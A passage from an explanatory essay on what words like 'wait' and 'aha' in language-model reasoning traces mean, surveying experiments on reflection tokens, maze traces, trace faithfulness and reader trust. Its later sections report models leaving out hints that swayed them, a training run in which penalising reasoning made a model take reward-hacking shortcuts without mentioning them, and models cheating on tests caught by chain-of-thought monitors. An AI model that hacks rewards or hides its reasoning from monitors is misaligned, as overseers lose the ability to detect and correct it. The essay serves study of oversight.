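|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

With the words banned, accuracy went up about as often as it went down, and the reasoning traces became 13% to 31% shorter. Some of the gains may have come from finishing within the length limit, because Wang and colleagues marked a response wrong if its reasoning reached 32,768 tokens. Accuracy fell more on some picture-based questions. On the hardest set, Kimi-VL's accuracy dropped from 34.8% to 27.5%.

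The models still reflected when they couldn't use these words. In one example, Qwen3-32B discarded a false solution and checked its answer against both original equations. Without the restriction, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times on the same problem. The experiment shows only that these models don't need the words; they may still need to check their work. Kou and colleagues similarly found that models could become much more accurate during reinforcement learning while hardly ever writing "wait".

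Some models depend more on these words. Qwen3-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the smaller models in its family, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the output of other models. On AIME 2025, banning the words lowered the smaller models' scores by more than 12 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models learned a fixed structure of reasoning that fails without these words. Size might also matter, since the smaller models differ from Qwen3-32B in both size and training.

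*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* complicates their explanation. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in that study had also learned from another model's output, yet discouraging a similar list of words hardly lowered its accuracy and saved about 1,000 tokens per response. The two studies used different models, problems and lists of words, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

### Better ideas that models abandon

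These experiments measure the final answer, but a model might have a good idea after "wait" and then drop it. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases by testing eleven models on 300 Chinese and 100 English rebus puzzles, which encode words or phrases through pictures, the arrangement of characters, and words that sound alike. Rebus puzzles seem well suited to this because, in a comparison across tasks, models averaged 0.53 "aha moments" per rebus puzzle but only 0.03 per problem on MATH-500, the mathematics test that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used.

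Guo and colleagues divided each trace into stages and recorded the model's candidate answers at each stage, the clues it had used, and whether those clues supported or contradicted the candidates. They counted an "aha moment" only when something triggered a real revision of an earlier idea and the model based that revision on evidence in the puzzle, so the word "wait" alone did not qualify. They then scored whether the revision improved the answer, the use of clues and the fit between the two, and whether the model kept the revision.

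Models often abandoned the better ideas they found. The share they abandoned ranged from 7.7% to 60.2%, and was highest for Doubao 2.1 Pro, which dropped 653 of 1,084. Models also often identified a problem without revising effectively. Qwen 3.7 Plus identified a conflict in 77.8% of its traces but then made an effective revision in fewer than half of those.

Even so, all eleven models' final answers were more accurate than their first answers. Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 50.0% to 58.4%, correcting 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changing 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones. Several other models gained less than 3 percentage points. Comparing two answers from the same trace avoids the problem that shifts happen more often in attempts that are already going badly. The gains suggest that reconsidering can help on puzzles that call for it, although some of the improvement may come from reasoning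 without an "aha moment".

Guo and colleagues also had models start over without their earlier reasoning after noticing a conflict. The models then kept wrong answers less often, so the earlier text seems to make a model more likely to stick with its first idea. But they found the right answers only slightly more often.

Some of the recorded traces may be summaries rather than raw reasoning. GPT-5.5's traces averaged only 154 characters per puzzle, about two sentences, while Kimi K3's averaged more than 19,000. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users their models' intermediate tokens. The results for these companies' models may therefore partly reflect how a summary describes the reasoning.

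### Mazes with the wrong working

The strongest evidence that a trace can help without meaning what it appears to mean comes from mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, to find a path across a 30 × 30 grid. The models started from random parameters and had never seen ordinary language. Their training traces came from A*, a standard search method that always explores the most promising cell next. It ranks each cell n by

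f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the number of rows plus columns still to cross. A cell three steps from the start, with four columns and two rows to go, gets 3 + 6 = 9, and lower scores come first. The trace lists each cell as the search discovers it and again when the search has finished with it. Unlike ordinary prose, such a trace can be right or wrong line by line, and a program can check it.

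The researchers trained one model on mazes and solutions alone, and it solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. A second model, also trained on correct traces (records of the search for a solution), solved 79.9%. They trained a third model on shuffled traces, so each maze came with its correct solution but a different maze's trace. This model solved 83.3%, although none of its traces was valid for the maze in question. In a similar experiment with cave-like mazes, the model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4% of one unfamiliar type, compared with 62.1% for the model trained on correct traces.

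Training on correct traces did not guarantee valid reasoning either. When a model trained this way faced mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training, only about 50% to 60% of its correct solutions came after a valid trace. In one model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 40.8% to 63.7% but lowered the share of correct solutions with a valid trace from 89.0% to 52.1%.

Writing a trace of one maze may help a model solve another because each token a transformer writes gives it another forward pass and another position at which to store results. The model might use these to work on the maze it was given while it writes about a different one. Consistency in the training data also seems to matter. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%.

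These results show that a trace can improve accuracy without describing the solution, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the trace before it is sound. They show less about what "wait" does in a large reasoning model. The maze models learned to write irrelevant traces because they were trained only on irrelevant traces. A large model first learns from human text, where the written reasoning is usually relevant to the problem, and it can use what it has learned about language to make its own reasoning useful.

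Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from ordinary text, and they describe the results as largely consistent. But on four of the five types of maze, the version trained on swapped traces did worse than the one trained on solutions alone. Their view gets more support from a study cited by Kambhampati and colleagues, in which a pretrained model improved at mathematics and programming after learning from traces full of incorrect calculations.

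Neither result shows that a large model's written reasoning has no effect on its answers. Nemotron3-Super-120B quickly lost accuracy when Zhao and colleagues removed its highest-scoring steps, so its answers must have depended on at least some of what it wrote. Nobody can yet check a trace from a model like R1 as strictly as a maze trace. It may run to dozens of pages of ordinary language, and there is no formal rule for deciding whether a sentence such as "wait, that can't be right" is valid.

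## How should a reader interpret such words in a reasoning trace?

Readers can't formally check a reasoning trace, so they have to decide how to interpret an "aha". The word could express something the model feels, report a change inside it, steer the tokens that follow, or repeat a phrase from human text. Each interpretation needs different evidence, and more than one can be true of the same "aha".

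### Four readings of "aha"

The claim that "aha" expresses a felt experience requires the most evidence. A reader would need a theory of consciousness that scientists had good reason to accept, and evidence that the model met the theory's conditions. The trace can't provide that evidence, because a model that has learned from human writing would produce the word whether or not it felt anything.

To show that "aha" indicates an internal change, researchers would have to find a change in the model before the word appears, then block that change and see whether the word becomes less likely. The experiments on confidence come close to this for "wait", but researchers have studied "aha" much less.

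To find out whether the word steers what follows, researchers would swap it for a neutral one and compare how the model continued. Kambhampati and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind for traces in general. They suggest thinking of a trace as text that the model has learned to add to its own prompt. If T is the task and A is the added text, the addition helps when

P(model solves T, given T and A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

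A can meet this condition without making sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that attackers can get past a chatbot's safety training by adding strings that look like gibberish. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares writing a trace to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the particular words hardly matter.

The evidence for whether a phrase is copied is in the model's training data and stages of training. Kou and colleagues have supplied much of this evidence for "wait". But a phrase learned from others can still report something, as it does when people use it. To show that "aha" is merely copied, researchers would have to show that its probability doesn't depend on how the model's work is going. That is hard, because the human writers the model learned from also tended to write "aha" when their work changed direction.

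The same words can play different roles in a single trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reproduces a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 works out an integral. R1 applies a standard shortcut, writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and then checks by deriving the shortcut from scratch. Later, after settling on option A, it writes "But wait: The options are labeled (A), (B), (C), (D)" and enters "A" as planned, so this second "but wait" looks like habit.

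### Checking "wait", "I remember" and other phrases

Suppose a model is calculating how long a pump takes to fill a tank and writes, "Wait, I thought the tank held 40 litres, but I remember the question said 50. I'm not sure about the flow rate either. I feel we're close, though."

A reader can easily check "I remember the question said 50" because the question is in the context. A memory from training is harder to check. If a model writes "I remember that this series adds up to π²/6", a reader can look up the sum but can't check whether the model remembers it. A person who says this usually learned it on a particular occasion, such as in a lesson or from a book, but training changes a model's parameters without recording when it learned what. If the model writes that it remembers the series from its student days, the claim is false, like Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud.

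"I thought the tank held 40 litres" describes an earlier state. If the trace used 40 a few lines above, the phrase only describes the text. If 40 appears nowhere earlier in the trace, researchers can rerun the model on the earlier text and look for 40 in its activations. If they find it, they still need to show that changing it also changes the phrase. Nobody can go back and check what a person was thinking five minutes ago. Models can be wrong about their own past. Claude accepted a word that had been forced into its response as its own choice after Lindsey planted the matching pattern in its activations.

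"I'm not sure about the flow rate" could mean that the model's answer varies, or that its answer is likely to be wrong. To test for variation, a researcher could have the model work out the rate 100 times from the same point. If it gets 5 litres a minute 98 times, it behaves as if it were sure. To test whether the phrase warns of errors, the researcher could collect many answers with and without it and compare their accuracy. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. But Palod and colleagues cite a study by Xiong and colleagues in which models were often overconfident when they stated their confidence in words, particularly on specialised subjects. The absence of doubt in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

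"I feel we're close" combines a forecast with a feeling. Researchers can test the forecast by letting the model continue and seeing how soon its answer stops changing. If the model wrote "I feel frustrated", they could look for a pattern of activations that appears after repeated failure and changes what the model does next. Finding one would be evidence that the model has a state that works somewhat like frustration. No existing test could show whether the model experiences it.

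Kou and colleagues' planted errors allow a rough estimate of how much "wait" should change a reader's mind. Take the rates at which OLMo-3 wrote the word after reinforcement learning, 73.7% with an error and 25.4% without, and suppose that one passage in ten contains an error. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(error, given "wait") = (0.1 × 0.737) / (0.1 × 0.737 + 0.9 × 0.254) ≈ 0.24

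The chance of an error is about 24% when "wait" appears and about 4% when it doesn't, compared with 10% overall. The word is therefore a good reason to reread the lines before it, though about three times in four they will contain no error. These figures apply to one model and to arithmetic errors that researchers planted, so they could be quite different elsewhere.

### Do traces make people too trusting?

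Kambhampati and colleagues warn that traces lead people to trust wrong answers. They rely on the experiment by Palod and colleagues, who are from the same group.

The participants were high-school graduates, whom the researchers chose because they would know the basics but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each judged R1's answers to eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were correct. Participants earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

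The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either R1's full trace, another model's summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. A different DeepSeek model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
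| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

On average, seeing a full trace helped people judge answers. They were correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer, because they accepted more of the right answers and about the same share of the wrong ones. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". Nor do they support the stronger claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that people who saw traces or summaries accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone.

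Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points. That is roughly four of the 100 or so judgments each group made of wrong answers. Even the seven-point improvement from showing both sides could easily be due to chance, and the main text gives no significance tests.

A different part of the results supports the warning better. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. A trace that seems to make sense may therefore make people less critical, but people may also call a trace helpful because they have already accepted its answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found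 that people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning was flawed.

Participants were also poor judges of what explained the model's behaviour. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's own trace. The model that wrote the argument had not produced the answer, so the argument could only be a plausible justification.

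Palod and colleagues compared whole traces, so their experiment can't show how "wait" or "aha" affects a reader. The only direct evidence comes from *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display traces. Some participants said that repeated self-checks and hesitations made them doubt the model more. Most others said these made them doubt it less, because they felt they understood the reasoning better.

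### What a trace leaves out

A reader can also go wrong by assuming that a trace mentions everything that affected the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

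Young extended the test to 12 openly released models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The share of these runs with an acknowledgment of the hint in the trace ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this share better than model size did.

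These percentages depend heavily on the method. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In an earlier test with different cues, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model therefore has no single disclosure rate that a reader could apply to any trace.

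Young also searched for words that acknowledged a hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence of hints and suppress mention of it in their answers. A more innocent explanation is that an answer is usually much shorter than a trace and leaves most things out. Either way, someone who sees only the answer misses much of what the trace reveals.

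Suppose a hint pushes a model towards option C, and the model writes a page of plausible chemistry followed by "Aha, it must be C". The "aha" might accurately mark a change of answer, even though the chemistry doesn't mention the hint that caused it. The shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings similarly gave reasons that left out position. A reader can therefore be somewhat confident that the model changed its answer, but much less confident in its explanation of why.

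### When training penalises the words

Training can also make a model stop mentioning something without making it stop doing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task.

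Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model, so the figures don't apply to Gemini 4 Argon itself. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

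A hypothetical model takes 100 shortcuts at the start of such a run and mentions 89 of them. By the end, the total has risen 26% to 126, and the model mentions about 80. Someone who counted only the mentions would think the model was improving slightly, although unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 11 to about 46. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

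A developer who wanted shorter traces might penalise the word "wait" and get a model that is unsure of its work as often as before but no longer writes the word. So if a model and its predecessor differ in how often they write "wait", they don't necessarily differ in confidence or care.

### Verify the answer, read the trace or look inside

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that people stop looking for meaning in traces and instead verify the answers, either themselves or with a separate checker. This works well in mathematics and programming, where the validity of a proof doesn't depend on whether the model wrote "aha" in its trace. It is less useful to people who can't check the answers, such as the participants in Palod and colleagues' study.

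In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues focus more on catching models that misbehave. They argue that an overseer can read a model's reasoning on the hardest tasks because long chains of steps have to pass through the written trace. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites Google DeepMind experiments in which traces were more faithful when the model needed them to complete its task. This may help explain the results with hints, since a model can follow a hint without writing any reasoning about it.

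*CoT Monitoring* also provides evidence that this kind of monitoring works. OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, to catch it cheating on programming tasks. They found that this could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

Verifying a model's output and monitoring its reasoning trace are compatible, and each can reveal problems the other misses. Suppose a model has to write a sorting program and instead writes one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. The program passes every test, but the trace may describe the trick. Conversely, an accurate trace doesn't guarantee that a program works, so the tests are still useful.

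The two sides disagree about whether to rely on traces for safety. Kambhampati and colleagues think that's unwise until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the tokens correspond to what the model computes. They also suspect that readable traces may become rarer as developers train models for correct answers alone. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage faithful traces.

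An overseer can use such words to detect misbehaviour, whatever they mean to the model, as long as the two keep occurring together. That connection can weaken during training, as it did in Google's training run, although the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The maze experiments raise a different problem for Korbak and colleagues' argument, because those models needed their traces to do well, yet the traces described the wrong mazes. A model can therefore depend on text that a person couldn't use. It is unclear how often this happens in models that have learned from human language.

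They also disagree about how developers should train models. Kambhampati and colleagues would let the tokens turn into anything that improves accuracy, even if people could no longer read them. They point out that R1's accuracy fell when DeepSeek trained it on readable English traces to stop it mixing English and Chinese. Korbak and colleagues want developers to protect readability because safety monitoring depends on it.

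Some developers may already be moving away from written reasoning. According to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra was to use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. Korbak and colleagues' argument guarantees less when a model can do more before it has to write anything.

Reading activations alongside the text would help with several of these problems. A probe can show that a model's answer was already fixed when it wrote "wait", or still unsettled when it wrote "clearly". Young cites research in which activations contained information about an answer's correctness that the trace left out. This approach can be combined with verifying answers and reading traces, but it requires access to the inside of the model, and a probe may detect information that the model never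 uses. If developers trained models to satisfy the probe, they might also repeat Google's mistake where it would be harder to notice.

Most people can't inspect a model's activations, and many never see a raw trace. When Quanta asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI how a model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, he said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and anyone could look at it. But OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A reader could check the proof, but couldn't tell whether any "aha" in the summary came from the model that found the proof, the model that helped with the summary, or one of the two experts.
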